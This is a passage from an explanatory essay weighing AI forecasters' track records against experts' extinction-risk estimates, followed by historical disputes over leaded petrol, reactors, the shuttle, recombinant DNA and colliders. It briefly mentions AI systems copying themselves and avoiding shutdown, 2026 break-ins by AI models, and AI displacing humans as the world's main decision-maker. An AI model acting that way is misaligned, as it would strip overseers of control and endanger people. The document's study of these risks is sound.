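| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The respondents' forecasts were almost exactly right for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high for software and too low for cybersecurity. Some respondents could use more recent scores than the table shows, because OpenAI announced a stronger model, o3, while the survey was open. On FrontierMath, the respondents were much closer than Todd and most of the LEAP panel, who had several more months of evidence.

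The respondents were not eminent. About three quarters said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, and most of those had five years or less. But they had chosen to answer a survey about fast AI progress, and half expected machines to outperform people at every job by 2030. Such a group was likely to forecast well in a year of fast progress.

Within the group, however, people who expected such machines by 2030 were slightly less accurate than people who expected them later, though the difference could be due to chance. A person can therefore be good at predicting next year's AI test scores without expecting such machines soon.

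The respondents did worse on events outside the laboratory. Their revenue forecast was about half the true figure, perhaps partly because the survey gave them an out-of-date starting point. They expected 2 per cent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6 per cent did. They also gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger posed by its models' knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did.

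In a single year, the same forecasters overestimated public worry and underestimated both sales and one kind of danger. A layperson who trusts them about benchmarks has no strong reason to trust them as much about how society will react.

### Insiders who were wrong

Todd's favourable verdict on company leaders depends on which ones he counts. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) is much harsher, though the site is anonymous and its scoring is crude. It marks as wrong both Dario Amodei's March 2025 prediction that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within six months and Elon Musk's prediction of AGI by the end of 2025. It also criticises Musk for postponing his date by a year each January.

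Amodei's error was smaller than Musk's. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so Amodei's forecast came true late, at least for firms like his own, and Todd's rule of stretching six months to as much as 18 fits it fairly well. A reader who applied the same rule to the forecasts Musk has made over several years would have expected AGI to arrive long ago. Whether company leaders look reckless or perceptive in a ranking therefore depends on whether it includes Musk.

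Insiders have also underestimated AI progress. While at Meta, Yann LeCun expected large language models to hit limits that they have so far surpassed, though his larger claim about the physical world is still unresolved.

Geoffrey Hinton made one of the field's best-known mistakes in 2016, when he worked part-time at Google. He said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train them. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had meant only reading scans, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

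Hinton's explanation is plausible, because software did become very good at reading many kinds of scan. But radiologists also talk to patients, advise other doctors and take legal responsibility for a diagnosis. Hinton was an expert on neural networks, but his forecast was about hospitals. That is a reason for caution when any AI researcher, employed by a company or not, predicts the end of a profession.

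Some company leaders were nearly right about 2026, possibly because they had early access to the next model. When they predict the next six months, they can be partly describing a model their company is already running internally.

Todd's comparison is also almost the only one that tests insiders separately. The XPT's experts mostly came from universities, research laboratories and think tanks, and LEAP combines industry leaders with academics. Their results show that specialists have predicted AI progress better than superforecasters, but provide almost no evidence on whether an Anthropic engineer predicts it better than a professor of machine learning.

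### Would any optimist have looked good?

AI improved unusually fast between 2022 and 2026, so anyone who always predicts fast progress now has an impressive record. Suppose a layperson thinks a forecaster named Carla is equally likely to understand AI or to simply expect rapid progress in everything. If Carla understands AI, she had perhaps an 80 per cent chance of predicting fast progress in these years, but if she always predicts rapid progress, she was certain to predict it. Her success should slightly lower the layperson's confidence that she understands AI, from 50 per cent to about 44.

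To tell the difference, a reader needs forecasts that something would stay slow. Todd made one in early 2025, when he said that most of the economy would carry on much as normal for a while. AI has not yet had large effects on economic growth or employment, but most other forecasters agreed with him, so he gets only a little credit. The XPT's experts failed this kind of test on hydrogen and carbon capture. Superforecasters also failed it but missed by less, perhaps because they tend to expect less change, which hurt their forecasts on AI.

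Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress. Prieto mentions a 2021 review of 64 Metaculus questions, which found weak signs that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. If progress slows again, the groups whose forecasts now look most accurate could have the worst records.

Vague forecasts, however bold, don't help show whose forecasts have been most accurate. *2025 in AI predictions* collects public statements from that year, including one by the physicist Anthony Aguirre that humanity had "about a year or two left to decide" whether to replace itself with machines. Nobody can score this forecast because no event would show that the time to decide had run out.

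The next large group of XPT questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the experts gave this a 9 per cent chance and the superforecasters 1 per cent. While that question rests on one man's judgement, official statistics will settle others, such as the share of adults in rich countries who have or want a job, and the share of the US economy that comes from software and information services. The answers to these economic questions will help show whether the people who were right about examinations and Olympiads can also predict AI's effect on the economy.

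## Does accuracy about AI progress show who is right about catastrophe?

In the XPT, the AI experts predicted AI's test results better than the superforecasters did. They also put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity about eight times higher. Their accuracy about the tests makes them probably right about extinction only if several further assumptions hold, and the evidence for some of those assumptions is weak.

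### What the two groups predicted for 2100

The tournament counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and as extinction by AI if it left fewer than 5,000 people alive. Hadshar gives the median estimates for AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) gives the median estimates for all causes combined.

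| Chance by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| Anything causes a catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Anything causes extinction | 6% | 1% |

The experts in the first two rows are about 30 AI specialists. Those in the last two rows also include specialists in the other threats, such as nuclear war and pandemics.

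The superforecasters thought AI was only half as likely as nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe but about five times as likely to cause extinction, so they did not dismiss the risk from AI.

Both groups could also be wrong in the same direction. Ezra Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the true figure need not lie between the two medians, because researchers know very little about how well people forecast rare events. Showing the public examples of rare events had lowered their estimates by a factor of nearly a million, but as of 2024 Karger's team had not tried this with experts or superforecasters.

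### What four months of argument changed

At the start of the tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction by AI was 6 per cent, and the superforecasters' was 0.5 per cent. By the end, these had fallen to 3 and 0.38 per cent respectively. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times.

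Even this change may not have come from persuasion. According to a comment on the institute's announcement, 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters, so the final median was taken from a different mix of people. Karger doubts that the dropouts would have changed their minds. He adds that news that more people were paying attention to AI safety may have reassured the experts.

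Nobody will score a forecast about 2100 for decades, and Karger and colleagues suggest that, without the fear of an embarrassing result, participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These believers also overestimated how worried other people were. The same bias could keep a doubter's estimate too low.

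Some participants blamed the debates themselves. Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, wrote in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2023) that he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, although he met only a small fraction of the participants. The organisers encouraged people to spread their attention over many of the 59 questions, but he would have preferred to argue about a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI might pass human ability. Many of his fellow superforecasters thought recent AI progress was hype, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He wondered whether most changes of mind were "the blind leading the blind".

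Others were harsher. In the comments under Hadshar's summary, participants recall a man who said that humanity could not die out unless God decided to end the world, and people who thought an event more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. Karger, who read the discussions as they took place, found some excellent but said others "felt like two 10-year-olds arguing". A few absurd answers hardly affect a median. But if many of the debates were poor, the lack of agreement doesn't show that good arguments would have failed to persuade people.

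### Were the more accurate participants more worried?

The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the tournament's 38 settled questions with their estimates of long-term risks, including risks from AI. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. On the whole, the accurate forecasters were about as worried as the inaccurate ones. If skill at near-term forecasting carried over to the distant future, the most accurate participants should have leaned one way on extinction.

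This makes a strong link unlikely. In a group of 169 people, a correlation of about 0.15 in either direction would have been statistically significant. The analysis could have missed a weaker link, or one that exists only among AI experts, because in a group of 30 the correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be significant. The scores also mix AI with other subjects, so an expert who forecast AI well but hydrogen prices badly might get an average score. The four benchmark questions are too few to rank anyone by.

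A correlation of zero means that these scores give a layperson no reason to prefer either the high or the low estimates of extinction risk, though one may still be better than the other.

The scores are so uninformative partly because people who disagreed about extinction mostly agreed about the near future. Karger's team compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the least worried third, and found little difference in their short-term forecasts. McCluskey thought the most promising exception was a question about the cost of the largest AI experiment in 2030. The most worried group predicted $156 million and the least worried group $100 million. By 2023 he had seen an estimate of up to $150 million for a model Anthropic was planning. If spending far exceeds both figures, both groups will have been wrong for much the same reason.

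When two people make nearly the same prediction, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 whatever happens, so the result can't show which of them understands the subject better. Karger compares the problem to telling a flat line from an exponential curve when only the beginning is visible. Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that this subject offers slow feedback and only "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

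On the long-term questions, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers, and those who did this best were less worried. The five best-scoring AI experts gave a median probability of 0.24 per cent to extinction by AI, compared with 3 per cent for AI experts in general. Hadshar treats this cautiously because the superforecasters did well mainly by predicting one another. They are a small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so their scores may partly reflect how well they know one another.

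Other forecasters with strong records are more worried than the typical superforecaster. A commenter on the institute's announcement gives the Metaculus crowd and a forecasting group called Samotsvety as examples, but acknowledges that the sample is tiny and that its members may influence one another.

### The study of 22 people who disagreed

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023, with fewer people and AI as the only subject. The institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, and asked them to spend eight weeks finding out why they disagreed. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The worried participants were all domain experts, recruited through the effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the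 study. Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with their time and money, and many consider AI a leading threat.

The 22 participants estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. The worried group's median fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent.

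Lack of effort doesn't explain the result well. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31, and by the end each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The worried group might still have engaged less deeply, since its typical member spent less than half as many hours.

The researchers then looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical worried participant and a typical sceptic by roughly 5 per cent, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

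The average is small partly because the sceptics gave a frightening answer only about a 1 per cent chance. If it came anyway, their estimate of the chance of catastrophe would rise tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 per cent, but would still be a twentieth of the worried group's figure. The study tested one question at a time, so several surprises together might have a larger effect, and people may misjudge how they would react.

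Many participants expected that progress in AI's abilities, such as impressive new test scores or large effects on the economy, would do little to change their view of the danger. The worried group wanted to know how alignment research would go. The sceptics wanted evidence such as new lethal technologies, or an AI system that harmed people while trying to gain power. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026 are closer to that kind of evidence than any mathematics score, although specialists still dispute how much poor security was to blame.

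Both groups thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow:

- how long AI would then take to become far more capable than people at everything
- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing every human would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI
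- how well society would respond to the danger

The worried group gave a median date of 2045 for AI replacing humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, and the sceptics gave 2450. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with the worried group seeing a 40 per cent chance of a very bad outcome from AI and the sceptics 30 per cent. But "very bad" included deep and widespread unhappiness as well as mass death, so the sceptics' 30 per cent was not an estimate of extinction risk.

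Critics of the study object that the institute picked people for their extreme views. A participant commented that failing to convince randomly chosen superforecasters would be much stronger evidence against an argument than failing to convince ones chosen because they reject it. This is right, and it applies to the worried group too. Their starting median of 25 per cent was about eight times the 3 per cent that AI experts gave in the XPT, so they can't represent AI experts in general.

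One of the two domain experts among the sceptics replied that the result is still informative, because the sceptics could have started with low estimates and raised them after finding flaws in their reasoning. The XPT did not select people for their views on AI, and few of its participants changed their minds either. The two studies suggest that this disagreement is hard to resolve through argument, but neither shows which side is right.

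### From a good record to a risk estimate

Someone might argue that the AI experts' estimates of extinction risk deserve more weight because the experts foresaw faster progress than the superforecasters did, and faster progress makes extinction more likely.

As a group, the AI experts did foresee faster progress, but the short-term forecasts of the alarmed experts were similar to everyone else's. The group may also have had another reason to worry. About 42 per cent of the XPT's experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. People in that movement tend to hear, often from the same speakers, that AI will advance quickly and that it could kill everyone. If someone learned both claims from one source, evidence for the first doesn't make them a better judge of the second.

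Participants may think that faster progress raises the risk, but the evidence from a survey after the tournament is unclear. Superforecasters gave a median of 0.225 per cent for extinction caused by AI by 2100, and 1 per cent for extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070. AI experts gave 2 and 6 per cent. (The lower figures differ slightly from those in the table because not everyone answered the survey.) As Hadshar describes it, the question that assumed AGI by 2070 asked about human extinction without saying that AI had to cause it. In the main tournament, the medians for extinction from any cause were also 1 and 6 per cent, so some or all of the increase may come from the broader question.

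Even if we accept the survey's results, most of the disagreement remains. Superforecasters who assumed AGI would be developed still gave a lower probability of catastrophe than AI experts who did not assume this.

Rapid, visible progress in AI can also lower the risk if it frightens people into acting. Six members of the worried group in the 22-person study lowered their estimates of the risk, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had paid more attention to the danger since the release of GPT-4.

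The step from progress to risk estimates is the weakest, because a risk estimate also depends on other probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives a 90 per cent chance of superhuman AI this century, a 50 per cent chance that people then lose control of it, and a 40 per cent chance that everyone dies as a result. Multiplied together, these give an 18 per cent risk of extinction. Another forecaster gives 30, 10 and 1 per cent, for a risk of 0.03 per cent. If superhuman AI arrives, the first forecaster was closer to the truth about progress. But replacing the second forecaster's 30 per cent with 90 only triples their estimate of extinction risk to 0.09 per cent, which is still 200 times lower than the first forecaster's.

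The XPT teams argued about these later links at length. Several pointed out that an AI would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places. One noted that about two million people live in the Sahara, and another said that an AI would be no more likely to bother exterminating isolated villagers than raccoons. Others replied that people could die as a side effect, for example if an AI removed oxygen from the air to stop metal from rusting. A forecaster's record of predicting AI performance on mathematics tests does not help decide between these arguments.

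The groups' other forecasts also differed much more about what AI would do to the world than about when it would be able to do it. The median AI expert expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, in 2046, and the median superforecaster expected one in 2060. But the AI experts saw a 25 per cent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters put the chance at 2 or 3 per cent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that even people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about risk.

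Even a layperson who accepts the whole argument should not change their estimate very much. Suppose they initially give equal weight to the AI experts' estimate of 3 per cent and the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent, which average 1.7 per cent. The benchmark results favoured the experts by perhaps 3 to 1. If that counts in full for extinction as well, their confidence in the experts rises from 50 to 75 per cent, and the weighted average rises to 2.3 per cent.

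### Base rates for an event that has never happened

The superforecasters' low estimates might come from a sound method, or from applying a usually sound method where it doesn't work. One reason to trust the method is that the world usually changes slowly and bold predictions about technology usually fail. AI had disappointed people for decades, and sceptics in the XPT recalled that the internet had done less for economic growth than its enthusiasts promised. Long arguments in which each step seems plausible also have a poor record. Someone who starts from these facts will need a lot of evidence before giving extinction more than a small chance. The same caution made the superforecasters more accurate than the experts on hydrogen and carbon capture.

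A base rate of zero is compatible with very different estimates of the risk from AI. Under Laplace's rule of succession, an event that has not happened in n trials has a 1 in n + 2 chance of happening in the next. If AI follows 100 major technologies, none of which killed everyone, the rule gives 1 in 102, or about 1 per cent. If the only fair comparisons are nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, it gives 1 in 4. Neither figure is a serious forecast, but they differ by a factor of about 25 only because they count different technologies. The record is also bound to show no extinctions, however high the risk was, because nobody would be left to record one.

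The worried participants in the 22-person study thought the sceptics took their base rates from the wrong cases. Every earlier technology needed people to run it, they argued, so its history can't show what happens when a technology is more intelligent than its users. They started instead from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived on new continents. This comparison also has an obvious weakness, because AI companies design their models, test them and decide whether to release them, however imperfectly, and mammoths had no such control over humans.

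The superforecasters' record on AI helps a little to answer this question. They closed their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and many of them wrongly thought AI was going through another bout of hype. According to a comment on Hadshar's summary, Scott Alexander reported that the institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, after GPT-4 came out, and most of them did not want to change their answers.

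Whether this was stubborn or reasonable depends on why their estimates were low. A superforecaster who gave 0.38 per cent because AI looked like hype should have raised that estimate by now, but AI's success at mathematics gives no reason to raise it if it was low because killing the last few thousand people in deserts and jungles would be very hard.

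## Who was right when builders and outside scientists disagreed about earlier technologies?

Builders of a technology and outside scientists have often disagreed about its dangers, and in some of those disputes it is now fairly clear who was right. Builders here include scientists paid by a technology's makers to judge its safety. Warnings came from both groups. An outsider measured the harm from leaded petrol, but engineers doubted the safety of their own space shuttle, and biologists raised the alarm about their own experiments with DNA.

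### Leaded petrol

In 1923 General Motors and Standard Oil began selling petrol with a lead compound that stopped engines from knocking. Some of the workers who made the compound went mad and died, and the story made front pages. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *50 years ago Building the case against lead*, the companies recovered by skilfully handling a federal investigation and then founding a research institute, the Kettering Laboratory at the University of Cincinnati, under a doctor named Robert Kehoe.

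Kehoe was also medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive. He argued that lead occurs naturally in the body, that people excrete about as much as they take in, and that it does no harm below about 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood. He wanted critics to prove harm before anyone restricted the product. Few could, because the industry paid for most of the research. Kovarik (2005) reports in *Ethyl* that the industry ignored early warnings and funded scientists willing to support it.

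A layperson in 1960 had good reasons to believe Kehoe. He had a medical degree, a university laboratory and decades of published studies, and few scientists contradicted him in public. Of Goldman's five kinds of evidence, only Kehoe's financial interest clearly counted against him.

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, was working out the age of the Earth from traces of lead in meteorites when he found that lead from the air and dust kept getting into his samples. He built an extremely clean laboratory to keep it out. In 1965 he wrote that the average American was suffering "severe chronic lead insult", and he estimated that people carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead. Kehoe had measured people who were already contaminated and taken their levels as normal. Patterson and his colleagues later found that the lead in Greenland's ice had increased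 steeply since about 1940.

Leaded petrol was bringing in $300 million a year by the 1930s, according to Athens Science Observer. Patterson had no such income to protect. He lost research contracts tied to the lead industry because of his warnings, and his department head faced pressure to dismiss him.

Patterson was an expert on natural lead levels, but whether the excess harmed people was a medical question outside his field. In 1979 the paediatrician Herbert Needleman reported that children with more lead in their teeth did worse on intelligence tests. As companies removed lead from petrol and food cans, the average American's blood lead fell by 78 per cent between the late 1970s and about 1990. Health agencies now know of no safe level, and Kehoe's threshold was more than 20 times the level that US officials treat as high in a child.

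In *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, Needleman (1998) asks why it took two years to put lead into petrol and 60 to take it out, and calls Kehoe the industry's designated spokesman. Needleman was a party to the dispute, so his account is not neutral, but the blood measurements support his side.

Kehoe did warn that lead paint was dangerous to children, but mostly in private, according to Nedrelow's *Using ToxicDocs in the Classroom*. As a history student, Nedrelow read his letters in an archive of industry documents. She attributes his public silence to his funding. People who heard only his public statements could not have known about these worries.

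### Nuclear reactors

The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes the difficulties this caused. In 1957 one of the commission's laboratories estimated that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. The commission did not publish a 1965 update that raised the estimate to perhaps 45,000. Officials said such an accident had about a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year, but that figure came from a poll of experts.

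Estimates of the risk varied widely. General Electric, which made reactors, put the chance of one dangerous failure to shut down at about 1 in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the commission, called this figure "nonsense", and other experts put the chance between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000.

In 1972 the commission hired Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to calculate the risk properly. Rasmussen was an outsider, but the commission's leaders hoped his study would bury the 1957 one, according to Wellock, the historian of the agency that replaced the commission. One commissioner, James Ramey, quipped that he would be against the new study if it showed the loss of a single life.

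His team used fault trees, diagrams that trace a large failure back to the small ones that could cause it. Suppose a reactor overheats only if a pump and its backup both fail, and each fails once in 100 attempts to start. If the failures are independent, the chance that both pumps fail is 1 in 10,000. Engineers can therefore use ordinary pump records to estimate the risk of an accident that has never happened. But if a single fire can disable both pumps, the risk could be far higher.

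The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), by Rasmussen's team, estimated that a reactor's core had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of melting per year. Its summary put the chance of an accident at any of 100 reactors killing 1,000 or more people at one in a million per year, the same as the chance of a meteorite striking an American population centre. The team said its probabilities for fatal accidents could be up to five times too high or too low.

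The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977) attacked the study, as did other outside critics. After a congressman also complained, the regulators asked Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, to review the study with six others. The six included a researcher from the electricity companies' own institute and Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who doubted that the method could ever justify high confidence in a very low risk.

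In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978), Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues praised the fault trees but could not tell whether the resulting probabilities were too high or too low. They were sure only that the team had greatly understated the margins of error, partly because it had too little data and handled shared causes of failure badly. In a television interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but that nobody could measure whether they were.

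The regulators accepted the criticism. In January 1979 they told Congress, in a statement sent by their chairman (Hendrie, 1979), that they were withdrawing their endorsement of the summary and did not regard the overall risk figure as reliable.

Ten weeks later, on 28 March, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Valves of this kind had stuck open nine times before at plants by the same designer. Thirteen months before the accident, one of the designer's senior engineers had asked for clearer instructions to operators after a similar incident at another plant, but nobody had acted on the request.

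American commercial reactors had by then run for roughly 400 reactor-years. At 1 in 20,000 a year, the chance of a melted core in that time was about 2 per cent, and at five times that rate it was still only about 10 per cent. One accident can't prove such an estimate wrong, but it is easier to explain if Rasmussen's margins of error were too narrow, as Lewis's group thought. The electricity industry disagreed. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* compares the group's findings with those of the industry's institute, and concludes that Rasmussen's figures most likely overstated the risk and at worst understated it by a factor of less than four.

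Rasmussen's team was nevertheless right about much of the detail. It had named small leaks and human error as major causes of meltdowns, and Lewis's group had complained that regulators were neglecting both. Rasmussen's team also expected most meltdowns to kill nobody nearby, and little radiation escaped from Three Mile Island. Wellock adds that the team surprised its sponsors by estimating a risk about 50 times higher than the one-in-a-million figure they had expected it to confirm. In 2011, a tsunami knocked out the backup power at Fukushima in Japan, and three reactors melted down from one shared cause.

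### The space shuttle

The shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a rubber seal, called an O-ring, in one of its booster rockets. The night before, engineers at the company that made the boosters had argued that it was too cold to launch, but their managers had overruled them.

Richard Feynman, a Nobel-winning physicist who had not worked in rocketry, sat on the commission that investigated the Challenger disaster. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while NASA managers put it at 1 in 100,000, a rate at which NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

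The engineers had evidence for their pessimism. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought careful selection and inspection might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people and that the shuttle's chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be.

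Managers also treated earlier flights that had survived O-ring damage as proof of safety. Hot gas had eroded the rings on those flights, in one case to a depth of a third of their radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when it was cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that if a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under a load it was meant to carry easily, the design has already failed. The O-rings were not supposed to erode at all, so nobody knew how deep the erosion would be next time.

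Feynman suggests that the managers may have given their figure to assure the government of success and keep its funding, or that they may have believed it because they hardly communicated with their own engineers.

NASA flew 135 shuttle missions before retiring the fleet in 2011, and lost two shuttles, Challenger and Columbia. If the risk had been 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of losing at least two would have been about 39 per cent. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million.

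Insiders' estimates can therefore differ by rank, but here they also differed by employer. NASA's managers again put the risk of a main engine failure at 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 300. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, said 1 in 10,000, and an independent engineer who advised NASA said 1 or 2 in 100. No shuttle was lost to a main engine failure. If the independent engineer's figures were right, the chance of having no such loss was between 7 and 26 per cent, so he may have overestimated the risk, though NASA also kept improving the engines after 1986.

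Feynman thought the checking of the shuttle's software was of the highest quality, in contrast to the carelessness he found elsewhere. An independent group tested each program as a hostile customer would, and everyone took any error the group found very seriously.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium related to those in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment.

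In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to pause two types of experiment: those that might spread bacterial poisons or antibiotic resistance, and those that used DNA from animal viruses. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that grew stricter with the suspected danger, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned these precautions into detailed rules in 1976.

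Neither side had much evidence, because nobody had done the dangerous experiments. The biologists knew how their laboratory bacteria behaved, but few of them were experts on how infections spread. They also wanted to pursue research that could make their careers, and some soon had money at stake. Herbert Boyer, who signed the 1974 letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. The biologists' alarm was credible because it went against these interests, but their later reassurances suited them.

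Some scientists thought the rules were too weak. Erwin Chargaff, a biochemist whose work had helped others discover the structure of DNA, objected that nobody can recall a new form of life once it has escaped. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, opponents of a planned Harvard laboratory persuaded the city to halt the riskier work for several months in 1976. The city appointed a board of local residents, who questioned scientists on both sides and decided that the research could go ahead with some extra precautions. The board showed that laypeople can reach a sensible decision on a technical dispute if given months to do it.

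NIH scientists then tested this fear by putting DNA from a mouse virus into laboratory bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. The mice hardly ever became infected, according to results published in 1979. The NIH had already begun to relax its rules, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments. Some critics stayed opposed, arguing that a few tests with one virus could not cover every danger. Biologists have since done many millions of recombinant DNA experiments and used the method to make insulin and other medicines, without causing the epidemic that Berg's colleagues feared. Their alarm was sincere and reasonable, but they greatly overestimated the danger.

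### Particle colliders

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start a machine that would smash atomic nuclei together at close to the speed of light. As Johnson recounts in *The Black Hole Case* (2009), Walter Wagner wrote to *Scientific American* to ask whether the machine might create a black hole. Frank Wilczek, a physicist who later won a Nobel prize, replied that this was not credible. He also raised the possibility that the collisions could produce strangelets, specks of an unfamiliar kind of matter. In theory a strangelet could convert the whole planet into more of itself. Wilczek called this implausible, but the press reported the idea.

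Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to examine the danger. Three theorists at CERN, the European physics laboratory, wrote a separate paper. Both groups based their arguments on cosmic rays, which are particles that cross space at enormous speeds. Cosmic rays have hit the Moon for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can produce, without destroying it.

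The argument needed repairs because debris from a cosmic ray collision moves fast and might pass straight through the Moon, while two beams that meet head-on can leave slow debris behind. The CERN theorists therefore considered collisions in open space, whose strangelets would drift into newly forming stars and make them explode. They used the number of exploding stars that astronomers see to calculate a risk below two in a billion per year. They concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years" (RHIC is the Brookhaven machine). But if the risk were as high as their limit, running it for that long would give a 63 per cent chance of disaster. Johnson reports that a physicist at Cambridge University later found serious mathematical errors in both groups' papers, all of which made the risk look smaller.

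The physicists had a lot to lose. In 1993 Congress cancelled a giant collider in Texas after spending $2 billion on it, and many of its scientists lost their jobs. CERN was building the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which raised the same questions. Francesco Calogero, an Italian physicist, complained that most of the colleagues he spoke to cared more about public relations than about complete objectivity. Wagner and others sued to stop the LHC, but the judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction without ruling on the science.

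Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked a different question: how likely is it that a safety argument contains a mistake? Call the disaster X and a sound argument A. Then:

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

The chance of disaster given in a safety report applies only if the report's argument is sound. Suppose a report puts that chance at one in a billion, but its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is 1 in 1,000. The total chance of disaster is then just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

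A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if readers checked them all closely. The CERN theorists' argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each would add up to a 0.3 per cent chance of error overall. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist at CERN, once spoke of a probability below 10<sup>-40</sup>, a number that no human argument is reliable enough to support.

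Ord and colleagues admit that the figure for the risk if the argument fails is much harder to defend. A bridge is not likely to collapse just because a proof of its safety contains a mistake. They also point out that their reasoning does not forbid everyday acts such as dropping a pencil, because nobody has a reason to think that dropping it is more dangerous than holding it.

Physicists responded usefully by adding independent arguments. In 2008 Mangano and Steven Giddings argued that any black holes the LHC made should evaporate at once. If they did not, they should carry an electric charge, and cosmic rays would have made similar ones that got stuck inside the Earth long ago without destroying it. If that argument also failed, black holes made by cosmic rays should have destroyed dense stars called white dwarfs, which astronomers can still see. The LHC could be dangerous only if all three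 arguments failed. It has run since 2009 without harm.

### Which side had the better evidence

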